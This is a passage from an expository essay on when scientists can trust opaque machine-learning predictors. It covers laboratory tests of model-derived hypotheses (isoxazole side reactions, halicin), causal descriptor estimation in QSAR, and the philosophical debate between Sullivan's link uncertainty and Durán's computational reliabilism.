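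Buckner argues that before scientists rely on such patterns, they need to know which are real features of the world and which are artefacts of the way networks process data. An artefact can still carry information. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows roughly where the sun was, even though its bright discs come from light reflecting inside the lens and would change or disappear with a different lens. A network could safely use flares to locate the sun in photographs from the same camera, but a scientist would be wrong to take them for objects in the sky.

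Changing the instrument or the method can help distinguish artefacts from real patterns. Non-robust features became much less useful when Li's team changed the learning method, as an artefact would. The retinal cue to a person's sex, by contrast, remained when the images changed from photographs to three-dimensional scans.

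## Laboratory tests and whether they can replace an explanation

Researchers can also test a pattern by making new measurements, without looking inside the model. In a prospective test, they record the model's predictions for new cases before measuring the outcomes. In an intervention, they change a factor the model seems to rely on and see whether the outcome changes.

A rain forecast based on wet ground would do well in a prospective test, such as comparing a year of daily forecasts with the weather, even though hosing the ground has no effect on rain.

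| Experiment | What success would show | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective test | The model predicts well for cases like those measured, whatever the reason | The model predicts these cases badly, for a reason still to be found |
| Intervention | The factor affects the outcome under the conditions of the experiment | The factor has little effect under those conditions, though it may still be a useful proxy |

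Altering a model's input, as DeGrave's team did with the markers on X-rays, differs from a laboratory test because it shows only what the prediction depends on.

### Compounds chosen to test an interpretation

Johnson complains that many papers on drug activity warn that correlation does not imply causation and then interpret the descriptors anyway. Chemists rarely design an experiment to challenge the interpretation. They may test the model on compounds they held back, but they seldom choose those compounds to probe a particular feature. Such a test shows whether the model as a whole passes or fails, but gives little information about how to improve it.

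Suppose two models fit the data equally well. One relies on molecular weight and the other on a chemical group that can form a hydrogen bond with the target protein. If the heavy molecules in the data usually have this group, both models will do well on held-out compounds. A chemist could distinguish the models by making and testing a heavy molecule without the group and a light molecule with it, because the models would make opposite predictions for each.

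Ahneman and colleagues ran this kind of experiment after fitting their model of reaction yields. They ranked the features by permutation importance, retraining the random forest after each shuffle. Four of the five most important features described the additive, and all four related to how readily it accepts electrons. The team therefore suspected that some isoxazole additives react with the palladium catalyst and use it up. Chemists had seen other metals insert into isoxazoles, but not palladium.

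To test the idea, the team picked the two additives in the test set, both isoxazoles, with the lowest and highest values of one of these features, the predicted NMR shift of a particular carbon atom. They mixed each with a simple palladium compound at room temperature. The low-shift isoxazole did not react. The high-shift one formed a new substance within an hour, and spectra gave strong evidence that palladium had inserted between the ring's nitrogen and oxygen atoms. The team then let each isoxazole compete for palladium with an aryl bromide, one of the usual starting materials. The palladium reacted only with the bromide when the competitor was the low-shift isoxazole, but it reacted with both in roughly equal amounts when the competitor was the high-shift one.

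The experiment could easily have failed, so it is good evidence that the side reaction exists. It is weaker evidence that the side reaction explains the low yields, because the palladium compound carried a different ligand from the four in the yield data, and the team did not measure how much the side reaction lowers the yield. The two isoxazoles also differ in more than their ability to accept electrons. A series of similar-sized isoxazoles that accept electrons increasingly readily would have been a stricter test.

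The result also doesn't settle whether the random forest used these features as chemical information, the subject of the later dispute over random codes. But the laboratory evidence doesn't depend on where the hypothesis came from. Ahneman and colleagues acknowledge that chemists could have reached it another way, and they advise against inferring causes directly from such a ranking.

### Estimating a descriptor's effect from existing data

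Making new compounds is slow, so chemists would like to estimate causal effects from the data they already have. *Causal Descriptors in QSAR* (2025) proposes to do this with double machine learning, a statistical method for separating the effect of one variable from the influence of many others. In its usual form, the method assumes that activity Y depends on the descriptor of interest D and on the other descriptors X as follows:

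$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + \varepsilon$$

Here θ is the effect of D, g is an unknown function and ε is noise. The analyst estimates θ in three steps:

1. Fit a flexible model that predicts Y from X, and keep the part of Y that it fails to predict, Ỹ.
2. Fit another model that predicts D from X, and keep the part of D that it fails to predict, D̃.
3. Estimate θ from how the two remainders vary together:

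$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \tilde D_i \tilde Y_i}{\sum_i \tilde D_i^2}$$

To limit overfitting, the proposed method makes its predictions for each molecule using models fitted to other molecules. It repeats the calculation for every descriptor, treating all the others as potential confounders, and then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported descriptors.

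In a simulation, LASSO and random forests consistently gave high importance to bulk properties, such as molecular weight, that had no effect but were correlated with the true causes. The new method rejected these properties and found the true causes. But the simulation included the true causes among the descriptors, and chemists cannot be sure that real data does.

If a cause is missing, the method can go wrong however good its statistics are. Let U be an unmeasured property that raises activity, so that Y = U + ε. Let D = U + e be a descriptor with no effect of its own, and suppose that U, ε and e are independent of one another and of X, each with variance 1. The method should give an effect of zero but will tend towards

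$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

With 100 molecules, this estimate would typically be almost six standard errors from zero. The false-discovery procedure would not remove it, because the association between D and Y is real. More data would make the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

Even when every cause has been measured, closely related descriptors make θ hard to estimate precisely. If the other descriptors predict 99% of the variance in D, the standard error of θ is ten times what it would be if they predicted none. It is also unclear what change θ describes, since a chemist who adds a hydrogen-bonding group to a molecule also changes its weight, shape and solubility. The method may be most useful for deciding which compounds to make next.

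### Halicin

The best-known prospective test of an unexplained predictor led to a possible new antibiotic. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested whether 2,335 molecules, mostly approved drugs and natural products, stopped *E. coli* from growing, and about 5% did. They trained a neural network to predict this result from a molecule's structure. The network starts with properties of the atoms and bonds, repeatedly combines the numbers for neighbouring bonds, and produces a list of numbers for the whole molecule. The team added standard computed features to this learned list. The AUC on held-out molecules was 0.90.

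They then applied the network to three other collections and tested some of the molecules in the laboratory, retraining it with the new results before moving to the next collection:

| Collection | Size | Molecules tested | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and drug candidates | 6,111 | 99 with the highest scores | 51 |
| The same | 6,111 | 63 with the lowest scores | 2 |
| Anti-tuberculosis library | 9,997 | 200 with the highest scores and 100 with the lowest | 0 |
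| Part of a virtual database | 107,349,233 | 23 with high scores and little similarity to known antibiotics | 8 |

The first collection provides the clearest evidence because the team tested molecules from both ends of the ranking. The highest score in the anti-tuberculosis library was only about 0.37, compared with 0.97 in the first collection, so the network correctly predicted that the library was unpromising.

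The result for the virtual database is impressive but less precise: with only 23 molecules tested, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 57%. The team also counted a molecule as active if it inhibited any of five species of bacteria, although the network was trained only on *E. coli* data. They did not test low-scoring molecules from the database for comparison.

Halicin was one of the 51 active molecules from the first collection. Researchers had been studying it as a diabetes treatment. The team chose it partly because it has little structural similarity to known antibiotics and partly because another model predicted low toxicity. In one experiment, they infected wounds on mice with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists the usual antibiotics. After about a day, five of the six mice treated with halicin had no detectable bacteria in the wound, while untreated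 mice had about 100 million per gram of tissue.

Halicin ranked 89th, so the team would have missed it if they had tested only the top 80. Four of the five other models they tried, including one that used only the standard computed features, ranked it between 273rd and 1,987th. The fifth, which used only the features the network had learned, ranked it 61st. The model whose inputs were hardest to interpret therefore ranked halicin highest, but one molecule is too little evidence to say which model is best.

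The network did not show how halicin kills bacteria, so the team ran separate experiments to find out. They first tried to breed resistant bacteria, whose mutations might have revealed the drug's target, but no resistant bacteria appeared in 30 days. They then measured gene activity and found that halicin suppressed genes for movement, an effect that earlier research had linked to a loss of voltage across the cell membrane. They therefore suspected that halicin disrupts the proton motive force, a difference in acidity and voltage across the membrane that bacteria need to survive.

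Halicin became less potent when the team made the surroundings more alkaline. It also weakened tetracycline, an antibiotic that enters cells with the help of the acidity difference, and strengthened kanamycin, which relies mostly on the voltage. These results support the idea that halicin removes the acidity difference and the cell compensates by raising the voltage.

A wrong prediction in this kind of search wastes little more than a laboratory test. Once the team had measured halicin's effect on bacteria, nobody had to trust the network's prediction. People need to trust a predictor much more when they act on its output before measuring the outcome, as a hospital does when it relies on a prediction to send a patient home.

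### Testing chemical explanations

Predictors that use other learned features have also succeeded in prospective tests. *Pre-trained molecular representations enable antimicrobial discovery* describes a network that learned to represent molecules from their structures, without data on their effects. Using a predictor built on these representations, researchers found three drugs designed for human targets that also stop *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing.

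James Collins, a senior member of the halicin team, later worked on a search that included an explanation from the start. The researchers screened 39,312 compounds against *S. aureus*, trained new networks and scored about 12 million more molecules. An algorithm searched the high-scoring molecules for "rationales", parts that would score highly by themselves. The researchers tested 283 compounds, and the active ones were more likely to belong to the structural classes these rationales defined. One class worked against resistant bacteria in mice. According to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, there is strong evidence that it also disrupts the proton motive force, without substantial damage to human cell membranes.

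The rationales therefore helped to find active compounds, which is a prospective test of both the explanation and the prediction. To test whether a rationale causes the activity, chemists could remove it from an active molecule, keep the rest of the molecule as similar as possible, and measure the activity again.

Software can make the same kind of change to a model's input. *Multiscale-Aware Graph Embedding Approach Uncovers LC-61, a Potent Anti-Leishmania infantum Compound* describes a model that predicts how active a molecule is against a parasite. The researchers replaced small parts of each molecule with chemically plausible alternatives and recorded how the prediction changed. Nitro groups attached to aromatic rings were among the parts that raised the predicted activity of active compounds. Chemists can use the resulting maps to help choose which compounds to make and test on the parasite.

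Comparing explanations with what chemists already know is cheaper than running laboratory tests. In *Framework for evaluating explainable AI in antimicrobial drug discovery*, Onawole, Blaskovich and Zuegg (2026) trained three models on 43,777 molecules with known activity against *S. aureus*. One used counts of 85 chemical features, another read each molecule as a string of characters, and the third represented it as a network of atoms and bonds. Their AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.88. The researchers examined the explanations for three well-studied families of antibiotics, including the one that contains penicillin.

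All three methods recognised the core structures of these families, but they gave quite different explanations of activity cliffs, which are pairs of similar molecules with very different activity. Cliffs are harder to explain but more useful, because a chemist who wants to improve a drug needs to know what a small change will do. A network that finds new antibiotics may therefore be a poor guide to improving them.

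*From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* argues that mechanistic explanation should define the next generation of AI for finding new uses for drugs, but accepts halicin as a counterexample in the early stages of a search. It regards experiments and explanations as complementary. Its other example is a study in which a model suggested two existing drugs for Alzheimer's disease, and researchers then used patient records to check whether people who took them developed the disease less often. Patient records provide weaker evidence than an experiment because unmeasured confounders may affect the result.

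### Sullivan on link uncertainty

Philosophers disagree about how much people need to know about a model before they can learn from it. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, limits understanding of the phenomenon more than the model's opacity does.

Sullivan starts with a very simple model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin when fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. The board ended up segregated. This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, but not whether they did. Evidence about why people move house, which sociologists found some years later, helps to answer that question, but knowing every move of every coin does not.

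Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low, at least for the mostly white patients in the data.
- One predicts diseases from medical records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so link uncertainty is higher.
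- One guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given one gay and one straight man, with five photographs of each, it was right 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose for such photographs. Link uncertainty is therefore very high.

Since all three cases are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that opacity cannot explain why they give different amounts of understanding. On this view, the follow-up experiments on isoxazoles were the right response to an opaque model, because they tested the link to the chemistry. The halicin experiments are less straightforward, because they explained how the drug works, but nothing connects that explanation to the patterns the network used.

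The comparison of the three networks shows that other things matter besides opacity, but opacity could still do harm. Whatever is already known about moles, a particular network could be using some other difference between the photographs, and only testing that network can rule this out. How much of a problem opacity is also depends on what counts as understanding. A doctor can learn from an opaque network that skin photographs contain enough information for a diagnosis, but explaining why one mole is more dangerous than another requires knowing which properties of the mole matter.

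In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) challenges Sullivan's account and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which, like Kepler's ellipses, describe a regularity without representing what produces it. Sullivan prefers to compare machine-learning models with highly simplified toy models like Schelling's. In a later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan argues that such models can contribute to scientific knowledge despite bearing little resemblance to what they describe.

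### Trust without transparency

Sullivan's question is about understanding, but a person may only want to know whether to believe a result. Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for Trust* that knowing whether to believe a result does not require transparency. They were writing about computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe the results of most simulations.

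Their alternative, computational reliabilism, says that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an analogy they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good cup from an unreliable espresso machine is luck, but someone who gets a good cup from a reliable machine can infer that the next will probably be good too, without knowing how the machine works.

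Durán and Formanek add that people should have reasons for considering the process reliable. They list four sources:

- Verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether substantially different models give the same result.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses of the methods.
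- Expert knowledge, which they regard as a rather weak source by itself.

Durán's *Beyond Transparency* applies the same approach to algorithms in general. The approach fits many prospective tests well. Finding that 51 of 99 molecules were active is a reason to expect more successes among similar molecules with similar scores, whatever the network's features mean.

### Conditions that the track record does not cover

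A track record gives much less support when conditions change. Durán and Formanek say only that a process reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in a similar one, and they warn against moving a method to a completely different domain. Stokes and colleagues report that accuracy falls as new molecules become less like the training data.

Rare errors are another difficulty, even if conditions stay the same. If a process has made no serious error in n independent tests, the highest error rate p still compatible with that record at the 95% level satisfies

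$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An algorithm that passes 300 tests without an error could still have a true error rate of about 1%. The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that some errors are so serious that a single one should end our trust in an algorithm, even if it hardly changes the success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses this objection.

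One of Durán's examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its navigation system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software had reserved for it, and the calculation failed. The earlier successes had all involved smaller numbers, so they were not evidence that the software would work on the new flight path.

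Durán replies that reliability is conditional. Eyesight can reliably recognise a barn on a clear day even though it fails in fog. Durán argues that people should likewise suspend their trust in a face-recognition system when everyone starts wearing masks, and resume it when the masks come off or engineers have adapted the system. If an error seems random, Durán suggests running the algorithm again under similar conditions, because a repeated error is probably systematic.

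This is a reasonable rule, but users can follow it only if they notice that a relevant condition has changed. A mask is easy to see, but a hospital that buys new X-ray equipment may not know that its diagnostic model depends on the style of the markers. Similarly, the number that Ariane's software could not handle was obvious only afterwards. According to Durán, formal verification of the software would have revealed the problem, but that requires examining the program rather than its track record. People therefore need at least some knowledge of what a process depends on to know where its track record applies. They can get this knowledge from experiments on the model as well as from a full explanation.

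Durán does not think accuracy alone is enough either. Two researchers claimed that a neural network could identify criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. Durán rejects that figure as evidence of reliability because the network had no connection to any theory of crime, such as one about its social or economic causes. Like Sullivan, he asks for scientific evidence from outside the model.

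Sullivan has since given transparency a larger role, arguing in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that the more harm a mistaken conclusion could do, the more evidence people need from outside the model and the more they need to know about how it works. By that standard, a laboratory can reasonably use an opaque network to choose which 99 molecules to test, but a court would need far more of both before using one to identify a suspect.
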